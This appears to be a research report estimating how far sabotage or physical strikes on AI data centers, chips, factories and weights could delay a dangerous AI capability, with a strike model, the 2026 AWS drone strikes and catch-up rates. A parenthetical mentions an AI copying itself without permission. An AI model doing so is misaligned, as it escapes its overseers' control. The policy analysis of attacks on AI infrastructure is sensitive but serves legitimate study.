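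Hitting the project's own chips would at least interrupt it. But training wouldn't necessarily have to start over, because developers regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the unfinished weights. Abecassis mentions checkpoints as a defense against sabotage too. Developers constantly measure a model's performance during training, and if they find that someone has corrupted it, they can return to the last good checkpoint and lose only the work done since.

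### One surviving copy of the weights

The same 95% success rate achieves much less against weights. If 30 sites each hold a copy and each copy has a 95% chance of being destroyed, there is a 79% chance that at least one survives. That copy is the complete model, and the developer can make 29 more from it, whereas one surviving data center would leave the developer with only a thirtieth of its computing capacity.

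Weights are also easy to store and move. Kimi K2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion weights. At one byte each, they take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection could copy them in about 13 minutes. The leading American developers don't publish the size of their models, but even a model with 10 times as many weights, stored at two bytes each, would take up 20 terabytes, which fits on a single large hard drive.

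Copies of a model accumulate even when no one is trying to hide them. Every data center that runs a model has to hold its weights, so a popular model exists in many places. The developer probably also keeps backups, and a cloud provider or government evaluator may have a copy. Whether all these copies could be lost at once depends largely on how careful the developer has been. If one administrator's account controls all the backups, someone who takes over that account can erase them all. But a copy on a disconnected drive in a safe would survive, and the attacker may have no way of learning that it exists.

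Stolen copies are harder still to find, because the owner may not know about them either. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, security at most AI laboratories is "remarkably lax", and well-resourced nations can get at their information. They present this as a reason sabotage would work, but it also means that other intelligence services may already have stolen a copy. In that case, even a perfect strike on the developer would leave the thief with the capability. The attacker might even be the thief, since a state that has broken in to measure a rival's progress may be tempted to take a copy.

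A strike on chips can delay some uses of a surviving model much longer than others. A model with a trillion one-byte weights needs roughly a terabyte of fast memory, which a single server with eight recent AI chips can provide. One such server might be enough for someone who wants the model to find flaws in one company's software. But the automated laboratory in Hendrycks's example needs thousands of AIs working at the same time, so its owner also needs a lot of surviving or rented hardware.

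Erasing every copy of a model may not remove the dangerous capability, because developers often train smaller, cheaper models to imitate a large one, a process called distillation. One researcher interviewed by Field and colleagues expected companies to keep their largest models to themselves and sell access to distilled versions. Distilled models are generally weaker, but one may retain the skill that worried the attacker. The attacker would then have to erase that model and all its copies too.

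Open release makes the list impossible to complete, since developers can't recall published weights. Deleting the original page stops new downloads from it, and withdrawing the license may deter law-abiding companies, but neither step reaches a file on someone else's drive. In the formula, *n* is now a large number that nobody knows, and it can rise during the attack. Arnold notes that open models from Chinese companies make the country's progress easier for American intelligence to follow. They also put the capability beyond the reach of any strike, so the attacker may get its clearest evidence at the moment when acting on it has become useless. (Other developers may also match a closed model through their own work, and an AI might copy itself without permission.)

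### Lessons from nuclear first strikes

Military planners have worked on a similar problem for decades. A disarming first strike, or counterforce strike, is meant to destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons before the enemy can use them. Govind Pimpale explains in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) that such a strike could start and end a war between great powers within hours, because the defender would have nothing left to retaliate with.

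Some scholars think a disarming nuclear first strike has become more feasible. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in 2006 that the age of mutually assured destruction was ending, and American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk* reports that they renewed the warning 17 years later. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale says their 2006 paper explains how such a strike might work in practice but makes several optimistic assumptions. He also describes a secret American study from 1983, which found that under generous assumptions a new and very accurate missile might destroy all 1,398 Soviet missile silos. If each attack succeeded or failed independently, a 90% chance of destroying every silo would require more than 99.99% reliability at each one.

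Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who study nuclear deterrence and AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, are much more doubtful. In a 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez for 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, Winter-Levy said that an attacker would have to find every missile submarine at the same moment. A single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so even one survivor would probably make any victory meaningless. AI might help find submarines by combining data from thousands of sensors, but seawater blocks radar and the oceans are noisy. The defender can also use countermeasures that can be cheaper and simpler than the attacker's technology, such as playing recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers or building decoys of the trucks that carry missiles on land.

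Lalwani and Winter-Levy also emphasize that nobody can test a disarming strike in advance. An AI might tell a president with 100% certainty that it has located all of China's nuclear weapons, but only the war itself would fully test that claim. An attack on AI has the same problem, because the attacker can practice on its own data centers but can't find out beforehand whether a rival keeps a backup in a safe.

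An attacker targeting AI has an easier job in some respects than one targeting a nuclear arsenal. Data centers don't move and are visible to satellites. A data center that survives can't launch a nuclear counterattack, so an attacker that wants only a delay can tolerate a few misses. The country that owns the data center may still retaliate with other weapons. Pimpale argues that nuclear arsenals are also more exposed than people think, because in peacetime most of the weapons are in known places, apart from those on a handful of submarines at sea.

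Even so, Pimpale expects a well-executed first strike to miss something, and his plan depends on missile defense to stop whatever the enemy then launches. Today's defenses couldn't do that. By his count, the United States has 44 interceptors, each with a 55% chance of hitting its target. If each went after a different warhead, they would stop about 24 on average. He thinks AI could make it affordable to build thousands more on the ground and about 100,000 in space, which would protect the attacker if the strike missed some weapons.

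The nearest equivalent for a surviving set of weights is control over the chips needed to run it. That can limit how many copies run at once, but to stop them all it has to cover every server that might run even one. Weights are also harder to find than a submarine, because a drive on a shelf gives off no noise or heat. A submarine that escapes a first strike has only the missiles it left port with, while the owner of one surviving file can send copies to a dozen countries within a day.

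## How long would recovery take after sabotage or the destruction of hardware?

Recovery can take hours or years, depending mainly on whether the attacker disrupted the computing or destroyed the machines. A developer needs chips to finish training a model, and still needs them to run a model whose weights survived.

### Sabotaged training runs

Chips in a large cluster break down routinely, so developers already prepare for interruptions. If they save a checkpoint every hour, they lose an average of half an hour of work in a crash, plus the time it takes to restart. An attacker who merely stops a training run delays it by hours, or perhaps days if the owner first has to make sure the intruder is gone.

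Covertly corrupting a training run can cause a longer delay, because the developer keeps training a spoiled model. Suppose hackers start distorting a three-month run at the end of week four. The developer notices at the end of week ten, spends two weeks on repairs, and goes back to a checkpoint from week four, losing eight weeks in total. If the hackers have also destroyed every checkpoint, the developer has to start from the beginning, but it still has its chips, code and data. The most time it can lose from one such attack is the length of the run so far plus the time spent on repairs.

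To gain more than a few months, the attacker would have to succeed again, and by then the owner would probably have fixed the software flaw used in the first attack. After a few incidents, cloud companies might also disconnect their most sensitive clusters from outside networks and screen their employees more carefully. Wildeford and Delaney add in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that a developer could move its training to another facility. They doubt that cyberattacks alone would completely prevent AI development.

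A defender of MAIM replied to Wildeford and Delaney that states preferring mutual vulnerability might agree to keep their compute centralized. That could keep later sabotage possible, but only if the target cooperates. Nobody has published good evidence of how much a long campaign of cyberattacks would slow a leading project. Such a campaign might also damage hardware, as Stuxnet damaged centrifuges, and recovery would then depend on how quickly the owner could replace it.

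### A model of strikes on compute

A quantitative model posted online in 2026 estimates how much destroying chips would delay the United States or China. Its author also published a longer paper, the code and an interactive version. Delaney mentored the project, so its conclusions aren't entirely independent of the article he wrote with Wildeford.

The modeler first chooses a milestone, such as superintelligence, and estimates how much "effective compute" a developer needs to train a model that reaches it. Effective compute combines the amount of hardware with the efficiency of the methods. If researchers find a method that needs half as much computing for the same result, their existing chips provide twice as much effective compute.

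The modeler then forecasts how much hardware each country will have, taking the growth of the world's AI compute from a forecast by Romeo Dean and its distribution from datasets of known clusters. China starts with about 14% of the total, but the modeler lowers this to 9% by the time of the strike, assuming that the United States will partly close off imports, smuggling and remote access to foreign chips.

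The forecast of better methods comes from the AI Futures Project. Researchers need chips to test ideas, and increasingly to run AI systems that help with the research. Destroying chips therefore delays the milestone both by leaving less hardware for training and by slowing the search for better methods. The modeler estimates the delay by removing the destroyed chips from the forecast and comparing the new milestone date with the original.

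The strikes come in three sizes. A minimal strike hits either the largest data centers or the chip supply chain, and a medium strike hits both. In a maximal strike, the attacker also keeps destroying new compute as it comes online. All three are physical attacks on hardware, and the modeler doesn't count the loss of engineers or weights.

The first result is that a minimal strike on data centers barely delays the milestone, even if it destroys 90% of a country's present compute, because so much new compute arrives afterward.

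### Why the damage washes out

A simpler calculation, which leaves out improvements in methods, shows why. Suppose a country has an amount of compute C₀ and doubles it every D months. After t months, it would have C₀ × 2^(t/D). Now suppose an attacker destroys a share f of today's chips, but the country still installs every new chip it had planned to install. After t months it has:

C(t) = C₀ × 2^(t/D) − f × C₀

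Let L be the amount of compute the country needs, as a multiple of what it had before the strike. It would have reached that level after D × log₂(L) months without the strike, and it now takes D × log₂(L + f) months. The difference is:

delay = D × log₂(1 + f/L)

If the country's compute doubles every 10 months and 90% of its chips are destroyed, it needs 10 × log₂(1.9), or about 9 months, to regain its old level. But if the dangerous project needs ten times today's compute, the loss delays it by 10 × log₂(1.09), or about 1 month. The delay is shorter because the destroyed chips would have made up only 9% of the country's compute when it reached that level.

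Destroying more of the existing chips can't help much. Even if the attacker destroys all of them, the country regains its old level after one doubling time, because the deliveries planned for that period equal its entire stock before the strike.

The result is very different if the country can't keep to its old construction plan. Suppose it has to start again from the surviving tenth and can only double that amount every 10 months. It then needs about 3.3 doublings, or 33 months, to get back to where it was, and it reaches every later level 33 months late.

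In October 2026, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, estimated that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter was doubling every 9 months. If sales grow at a steady rate for several years, the total installed computing power grows at nearly the same rate. In January, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* had given a doubling time of 7 months for global AI computing capacity.

The delays are proportional to the doubling time, so slower growth makes a strike more effective.

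| Doubling time | Regaining today's level | Reaching ten times today's level | Restarting from the surviving tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 6 months | 1 month | 23 months |
| 9 months | 8 months | 1 month | 30 months |
| 10 months | 9 months | 1 month | 33 months |

New capacity grew about sixfold a year in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. There are signs that growth is slowing again, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between generations of chips.

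Replacement chips are often more powerful than the ones they replace. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, the chipmaker Broadcom increased its shipments of TPUs, a type of AI chip, by about 65%. Epoch AI found that the total computing power of those shipments doubled, because a larger share of the chips were a more powerful type. An owner who lost old chips in a strike could therefore rebuild the same capacity with fewer new ones.

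### Chip factories as targets

An attacker may prefer to stop chip production if new chips would replace the ones destroyed. The modeler counts fewer than about ten factories worldwide that make the most advanced AI chips or do the advanced packaging that joins processors to their memory. Destroying them would probably eliminate more than 90% of future compute for years, even if the companies that make the memory and the manufacturing equipment were unharmed. Striking only TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of America's AI chips, and SMIC, its main Chinese counterpart, would still leave the whole industry short of chips.

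Chip factories are slow to replace. TSMC announced its first factory in Arizona in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024, in peacetime and with all its suppliers intact.

The same simple calculation can compare attacks on existing chips with attacks on future ones. The delays below are in months and assume a doubling time of 9 months. They overstate the effect of attacks on factories because they assume the owner never restores lost production.

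| What the attack removes | Delay to today's level | Delay to twice today's level | Delay to ten times today's level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of existing chips | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| 90% of future chips | 0 | 22 | 29 |
| 90% of existing and future chips | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 90% of existing and 99% of future chips | 59 | 59 | 60 |

An attack on chip factories does not delay a project that already has enough chips. If the project needs ten times as many as it has, the attack delays it by more than two years.

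The full strike model has the same pattern. At its peak, the delay from attacking the supply chain is nearly ten times the delay from attacking data centers, but this advantage is mainly limited to the early years, before most of the necessary chips have been made. By the time there is convincing evidence that AI has become very powerful, the developer has already installed most of what it needs, so an attacker who waits for that evidence has to attack data centers instead.

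The medium strike, which attacks both chip factories and existing chips, doesn't increase the peak delay much. But it makes the delay last even when it would be too late to attack only the factories, because a country that has lost its existing chips depends on new ones again.

In the maximal strike, the attacker destroys 90% of the existing compute, then 90% of the new compute every month. If the factories were intact, a country would keep a tenth of both its existing and its new compute, which gives the 30-month delay in the third row of the table. The modeler assumes that the factories are destroyed too. If they would have made 90% of future chips, and the attacker destroys 90% of the remaining deliveries, about 1% of the planned chips survive, as in the last row.

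The modeler finds this strategy much more effective than a single strike, partly because a laboratory with plenty of chips can absorb a small loss by dropping its least promising experiments, but once most of its chips are gone, it has to drop important ones. However, monthly attacks on another country's data centers amount to a long war and would make it much harder to negotiate peace.

Attacks on factories can also hurt the attacker. China depends heavily on Nvidia chips made by TSMC, imported legally or not, so an attack on America's chip supply would slow China's own projects. China would also need to destroy more targets than the United States would, and its military is less able to reach distant ones. The modeler considers a first strike by China almost infeasible for these reasons, even before accounting for retaliation.

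### One to five years

Across the scenarios, the modeler expects physical attacks on compute to delay a determined country by roughly one to five years. An attack in the last year before superintelligence never causes a delay of more than three years. By then, the country has most of the hardware it needs, and AI systems are helping to improve methods fast enough to make up for much of the loss.

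That limit is lower than the five years in the last row of the table because the simple calculation includes only hardware. In the full model, researchers keep finding methods that need less hardware.

These delays apply to a model that nobody has finished training. Even if a strike delayed the next training run by three years, the owner of a finished model could load a backup onto rented chips and have it running again in far less than a year.

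All of these figures also assume that the attacker destroys the stated share of compute. The modeler conservatively expects that this would require hitting several dozen targets, and one site may contain several buildings that the attacker has to hit separately. The chance of destroying every target can be low, as the earlier calculation for a complete strike showed.

Whether several dozen targets would be enough depends on where the chips are. The modeler assumes that most future compute will stay in a few very large clusters. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives some support for this, showing that the record power capacity for a single site has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024. But the 86 sites Epoch AI had cataloged by September 2026, spread across several countries, held only an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. If someone destroyed all 86 and construction continued as planned,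 the world would regain its old level in about five months and reach ten times that level about two weeks later than it otherwise would have.

### Giving the surviving chips to one project

A government can also reduce the delay by taking over the surviving chips and giving them to its leading laboratory. The modeler assumes that the laboratory gets nine-tenths of the surviving chips and of all later additions, and uses them all for AI research. Before the strike, the laboratory had used 37% of its best compute to serve customers.

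A made-up example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the leading laboratory owns 25% of the country's compute and uses 63% of that for research, which is about 16% of the national total. A strike then destroys 90% of the country's chips. If the laboratory gets nine-tenths of the surviving compute for research, it has 9% of the old national total, which is a little more than half of what it used for research before.

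In the strike model, if the government puts the country's compute under one project in the same month as a medium strike, it nearly cancels the delay. After an attack on the supply chain alone, the same step can leave the leading laboratory better off than if nobody had attacked. The modeler gives the example of a Chinese blockade of Taiwan that frightens the American government into doing this. The blockade would reduce the supply of new chips, but the project would receive so many existing ones that it might finish earlier.

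In practice, a government might need longer than a month. The surviving chips would be of different types and in different places, and a single training run works best on similar chips with very fast connections between them. Many would belong to companies that use them for other work, some of it important to a country under attack. The transfer would probably help with research sooner than with a large training run, because a laboratory can run separate experiments at separate sites.

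The government may also have concentrated its compute before the attack. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, predicts that China will probably build clusters of 100,000 or more chips so that at least one of its laboratories can nearly match the American ones. This supports the idea that a government would concentrate its chips when it felt it was behind. But a country that has already done so has fewer chips left to reassign after a strike, and the attacker has a more obvious target. The modeler's large offset applies to a country whose compute is still divided among many owners and uses at the time of the attack.

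### Would construction continue?

The strike model's most important assumption is that the targeted country keeps building. The modeler admits that a physical attack would discourage private investors and insurers, who don't want to pay for billion-dollar targets. The estimates therefore apply to a government that spends whatever is necessary to keep to the original schedule.

If construction stops for a year and then resumes along the old growth curve, the whole plan moves back by a year. With a doubling time of 9 months and 90% of the chips destroyed, this pause raises the delay in reaching ten times today's level from about 1 month to 13. If the country instead keeps building but can afford only half of what it had planned, the delay is about 10 months. In both cases, the lost construction adds far more delay than the destroyed chips do.

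Investors have strong reasons to avoid a place where they expect delays. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) compared the economics of data centers in different countries and found that speed mattered more than any other factor. A one-year delay would cost an American facility more than a doubling of its electricity price would. In a scenario where war in the Middle East slows construction in the United Arab Emirates by a year and a half, the country falls to fourth place in the ranking.

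A threatened country might therefore lose private investment even if very few of its data centers were hit. Much of that money could go to safer countries, so construction might slow much less worldwide than in the targeted country. This would help an attacker who wants to hold back one rival, but not one who wants to prevent anyone from having the capability.

The government could fund the rebuilding in place of the investors. The bill would be large, because chips and other computing equipment make up most of the cost of a data center, as the Carnegie Endowment notes, and their prices are similar everywhere. Money would be of limited use if the attack had destroyed the chip factories. The government might pay anyway if it were convinced that superintelligence will decide its survival. But it might not if it saw the strike as proof that the race had become too dangerous, and then the delay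 would last longer than any of the modeler's estimates.

The forecast of AI progress is another source of uncertainty. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) predicts the full automation of coding about 3 to 5 years later than the AI Futures Project's earlier model did, largely because the forecasters now expect AI to speed up research less before that point. This revision is as large as most of the delays in the strike model. Some of the error cancels out because the modeler compares two dates from the same forecast. But how fast AI improves its own methods affects the two dates differently, and the three-year limit depends on that improvement being fast. If methods improve more slowly, chips will matter more and destroying them will gain more time.

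### The strikes on Amazon's data centers

In early March 2026, during the US-Israeli war with Iran, Iranian drones damaged three data centers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), the world's largest cloud provider. The drones hit two in the United Arab Emirates directly, and a nearby strike damaged the third, in Bahrain, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026).

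Much of the harm came after the impact. EnterpriseAM, a business news service that used AWS, reported that the strikes damaged the buildings and cut off the power, and that the fire suppression systems then caused water damage. Such attacks can put a data center out of service without destroying most of its computers.

Amazon's first estimates of the repair time were much too short. 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai* quotes an early notice in which Amazon promised connectivity within several hours, and a later one in which it expected recovery to take at least a day. Amazon soon began to call the recovery "prolonged". On April 30, about two months after the strikes, it said that restoring its operations would take several more months. Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026) counted 37 disrupted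 services in the Emirates on the company's status page.

Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* (2026) reported that in early May neither the Emirati nor the Bahraini region could yet support customers' applications, and that Amazon had suspended billing. The same article put full recovery at nearly half a year, a figure that news outlets with better access to Amazon didn't repeat. It is unclear whether the company kept to its estimate. If the owner of a damaged site can expect repairs to take hours when they will take months, an attacker looking at satellite pictures would have trouble judging how much time it had gained.

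The interruption was serious but temporary. The strikes caused widespread disruption to the local banking system, Georgia Tech notes, and delivery and payment services also went down. Cloud companies normally keep several data centers in the same region so that one can take over if another fails. Christian (2026) explains in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* that this backup failed because the attack damaged several sites at once.

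Many customers recovered long before Amazon could repair its damaged data centers. Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months* reported that Amazon advised customers to move what they could to other regions and restore the rest from remote backups. EnterpriseAM moved its website to another AWS region and restored the missing data from copies on its own computers. The ride-hailing company Careem and the food-delivery company Talabat were also running again by then. These customers could recover as soon as they found a surviving copy of their data and some spare computers, without waiting for the repairs.

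A developer whose finished model ran in a damaged data center could probably move it to another one, as a website's owner could, provided the developer had a backup and could rent suitable chips. A large training run would be harder to move. It may need tens of thousands of advanced chips connected to each other at one site, and few other sites have that many free. The developer might have to wait for repairs, even if the training run lost only an hour of work when the power failed.

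Amazon's repair time is also a poor guide to how long recovery would take after a deliberate attack on AI. A few drones damaged these buildings, whereas an attacker trying to stop a training project might aim to destroy all of its chips, power supply and cooling. The project's owner would then have to replace equipment that may have a long waiting list. On the other hand, Amazon was repairing a regional business during a war and a fragile ceasefire, and its customers could use its data centers elsewhere in the meantime. A government that considered a damaged cluster essential to its survival could give it first claim on builders, generators and chips, and might well finish sooner.

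## Could the capability be created again elsewhere, with less hardware?

After an attack on one developer, the others keep working. T_elsewhere, the time until one of them reaches the capability independently, depends first on how far behind they are on the day of the attack, then on what they can learn from the leader and how fast the compute they need is falling.

### How far behind are the others?

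The closest followers are usually other companies that keep their weights private. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined 1,324 test scores from 179 models into a single scale of capability. The ten best models, which included some from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, were within about 0.2 units of each other. The best score was rising by about 0.55 units a year, so 0.2 units is a little over four months of progress.

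Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models lagged the leading models by an average of four months between January 1 and May 28, 2026. For each day in that period, it looked for the last date on which the leading model was not clearly better than that day's best open model, meaning that any lead in its score could be due to chance. The average lag was six months if the open model had to outscore the older leader.

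That lag is in general ability, but the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has also measured the lag in cyberattack skills. According to its July 2026 comparison, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the best open model it tested was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months earlier. On a simulated company network, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model released almost seven months before it. Through most of 2025, open models had been 6 to 10 months behind.

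The lag may be longer than these figures suggest. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis posted online, found that the gap is almost twice as large on private tests, which developers can't prepare for, as on public ones. Leading companies also don't release everything they have. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open models will match the unusually large jump in cyber skill that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyberattack than the strongest closed American models. AISI and CAISI later tested Kimi K3, a stronger open model from Moonshot AI, and it was also far behind the leading American models on offensive tasks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*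 put the cyber lag at 6 to 7 months, using its own tests and the newer GLM-5.3.

Even the longer estimates leave an attacker little time. Suppose the leader reaches a dangerous level of skill in March, an attacker destroys its project in June, and an open model reaches the same level in September. The rest of the world would still get the capability three months after the attack. By October, the attack would have no remaining benefit outside the leader's country, and perhaps little inside it.

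The measured lag describes followers who have a leader to learn from, though. If an attack removes the leader, they may take longer to catch up, as in Gan's scenario. Planners also can't use an average lag to predict when a particular skill will spread, because an open model may already be good enough for one dangerous purpose while it trails badly on another. For example, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each.

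### Learning from a rival's answers

A competitor can learn from a finished model without obtaining its weights. It sends the model many questions, saves the answers (often with the reasoning that leads to them), and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This is also distillation, but the company that built the "teacher" model may not know it is happening.

Anson Ho collects the evidence in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). In the clearest case, several smaller models were trained on answers from DeepSeek-R1. R1 solved 79.8% of the problems on a test from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. The smaller model with 32 billion weights solved 72.6%, the one with 7 billion solved 55.5%, and the one with 1.5 billion solved 28.9%. On an easier mathematics test, the smallest model solved 83.9%, against 97.3% for R1. So a small model can learn most of a large model's ordinary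 skill, but much less of its skill on the hardest problems.

The answers needed to distill a model take up little storage. Ho says about 4 billion tokens (short pieces of text) are enough to distill R1. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on the answers of its model Claude, and MiniMax may have collected as many as 100 billion tokens, or 400 gigabytes at about four bytes per token. An attack that shuts down the teacher stops a follower from collecting more answers, but the follower can keep training on those it has already saved.

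Sources disagree about how much distillation contributes to the strongest open models. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* argues that it played at most a relatively small part in that model, and that Moonshot mainly applied known methods well. The Decoder's headline suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 is so much weaker at cyberattacks than the American models. Both could be right if copying another model's answers helps with common tasks but does little for the rarest skills.

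Ho guesses that distillation can cut the compute a company needs severalfold, but not tenfold, which is roughly the gap many Chinese and open-model developers would have to close. He also expects a student model to need its own trial-and-error training to reason well in many settings. But Ho is asking whether these developers can compete with leaders who keep improving. Someone planning an intervention has to worry about when anyone reaches a fixed level of capability, which is easier. Ho also thinks the savings are much larger for a developer that wants only a narrow skill, and some dangerous capabilities are narrow.

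### How researchers measure better methods

The compute needed for a given capability keeps falling. Researchers call this algorithmic progress, though part of the improvement comes from better training data, and they express it as a yearly factor. At 3× a year, if a model took 90 days to train on a certain cluster, an equally capable model would take 30 days on the same cluster a year later.

The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), an earlier paper on which Ho was the first author. It starts from a formula for a model's prediction error, L:

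L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of weights, D is the amount of training data, and E is the error that would remain however large N and D became. The other letters are constants. Ho and his co-authors replaced N and D with "effective" values that grow exponentially from year to year, so that a 2023 model behaves like a larger 2013 model trained on more data. They fitted this formula to models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the pre-training compute needed to reach a given error had fallen by about 3× a year. With updated data, the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5× to 64×. The formula falsely assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods at any one time. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho concedes that this objection could be devastating.

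For their 2025 paper, Ho and colleagues used the single capability scale instead. They assumed that a model's capability is

C = k × log(F) + b

where F is its training compute and b is the quality of its methods. Models that one company trains in the same way but at different sizes show how much capability extra compute buys, which gives k. Once k is known, the rise in b over the years shows how much the methods have improved. The answer was about 6× a year, but it ranged from 2× to 50× depending on which family of models they used to find k. They had only 12 suitable models, all from Meta's Llama series.

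MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates more directly how fast the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls. For each level of capability, it draws a line through the successive models that reached that level with less training compute than any before them. The median decline across levels was 16× a year, and a weighted average was about 60×. One Alibaba model outperformed another that the company had released seven and a half months earlier, using about a tenth of the training compute.

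These estimates differ partly because they cover different things. The 3× figure leaves out post-training and stops in 2023, before reasoning models. MIRI's figure includes post-training and reasoning models, and it counts distilled models, which Ho and colleagues left out of their main estimate. It also compares models at their highest reasoning effort, so some of the compute saved in training is offset by the extra compute needed for each answer.

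The remaining variation is noise, and it is large. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* finds rates for individual capability levels from about 2× to about 30,000× a year. One reason for the highest rate is that xAI's Grok 3, which used a huge amount of compute, was the first model recorded at that level, and a model that used far less compute matched it about a week later. Methods had not improved tenfold in that week. After a critic objected, the author removed Grok 3 and another compute-heavy model, which lowered the average to 44× and left the median at 16×. The author expected 20× for the following year, with an 80% chance that the true figure was between 2× and 200×. Ho's best guess is 10×, with an 80% range of 2× to 50×.

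MIRI's figure is for catching up to a level that somebody has already reached. A follower then knows the goal is possible, may have read how the leader got there, and can often distill the leader's model. If an attack comes before anyone has reached the capability, followers have none of this help, so one of the lower rates is probably a better guide. The catch-up rate applies if the attack comes after the leader has released the model.

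### Three years later

Suppose a capability takes 5 × 10²⁶ computing operations to train today, roughly Epoch AI's speculative estimate for Grok 4. The table shows what it would take three years later. The last column is based on a 100-day training run on chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

| Improvement per year | Operations needed after three years | Chips needed for 100 days |
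|---|---|---|
| None | 5 × 10²⁶ | 145,000 |
| 3× | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 5,400 |
| 6× | 2.3 × 10²⁴ | 670 |
| 16× | 1.2 × 10²³ | 35 |

At 3× a year, the project still needs a substantial data center. At 6×, it needs slightly less compute than Epoch AI thinks DeepSeek used for V4-Flash, a small model that it released in April 2026. At 16×, five ordinary servers would do, and no satellite could pick out the building that held them. (The falling ceiling on compute in Yudkowsky's moratorium is meant to allow for this.)

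The last row is too uncertain to rely on. MIRI's forecast covered one year, and applying 16× a year for three years extrapolates from noisy data. At 60× a year, the same arithmetic gives less than one chip, which is hard to believe. Ho has similar doubts about his own estimate of 10× a year, because it would mean a millionfold gain in efficiency over the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, yet the two designs don't look that different.

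The same rates show how quickly better methods could make up for lost hardware. If an attack leaves a tenth of the chips and nobody adds any, methods that improve by a factor of g each year restore the old capacity in log(10)/log(g) years. That is about 25 months at 3× a year, 15 months at 6× and 10 months at 16×. In the earlier example, an owner who restarted with a tenth of its chips and doubled them every nine months needed 30 months to recover. If methods also improved by 3× a year, the owner would need about 14 months.

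### What would slow this down

Methods would probably improve more slowly after most of the chips were gone, because research needs chips too, but those recovery times assume the old pace. According to Epoch AI, AI companies use most of their compute for experiments, and a researcher who helped train GPT-4.5 has described many ideas that look good in a small test and fail in a large one. The slowdown in research, which the strike model already counts, helps an attacker who destroys chips nearly everywhere. If the attacker destroys chips in only one country, researchers elsewhere can keep experimenting, and some of what they find will reach that country.

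Some improvements also help small projects less. In an experiment described by Epoch AI, researchers compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older design. With 10¹⁵ operations of training, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient, and with 30 times as much training it was 26 times as efficient. If most progress is like this, part of the measured gain comes from the growth of training runs and would shrink if everyone had to return to smaller ones. However, the researchers used at most 10¹⁸ operations to train a model, which is tiny by current standards, and they didn't test improvements in data.

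Better data may account for most of the progress. Developers now filter and rewrite their training data, pay specialists to write examples, and use strong models to produce more. An attack on the leading developers would interrupt the supply of new data, but existing datasets are ordinary files, and anyone with a copy could still train on them with a small cluster.

### Can know-how be lost?

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that the atomic bomb could be uninvented. They said the common view that it can't be rests on the assumption that knowledge can be written down completely. Much of what a weapons designer knows is tacit, meaning that people learn it by practice, usually beside someone who already has the skill, and can't put all of it into words. The American designers they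 interviewed relied on computer simulations but needed years of experience to judge when to trust them.

The history of the bomb's spread supports this. Soviet scientists had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from spies, and Britain had scientists who had worked on it at Los Alamos. Both countries still took years to build their own. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if governments stopped designing and testing weapons for long enough, the last experienced designers would retire without training successors, and a country that wanted the bomb again would have to partly reinvent it. They thought this would still be possible, because the new designers would have documents to work from and would know from the start that a bomb could be built.

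If AI skills also faded without practice, removing a capability could become more durable with time. But the fading takes decades in which nobody practices, and no single attack can bring that about. After an attack on data centers, most of the engineers would still be alive and could find work wherever there are chips. The argument therefore supports a long prohibition better than it supports an attack.

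AI engineers also write down more of what they know. A bomb blueprint still needs skilled people to machine the parts, whereas a computer can run a training program directly, and the program works the same way for a novice as for an expert. After DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months, using limited public information. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several competitors followed within months, some using several times less training compute. Epoch AI gives both examples and suggests that knowing something is possible speeds up imitators.

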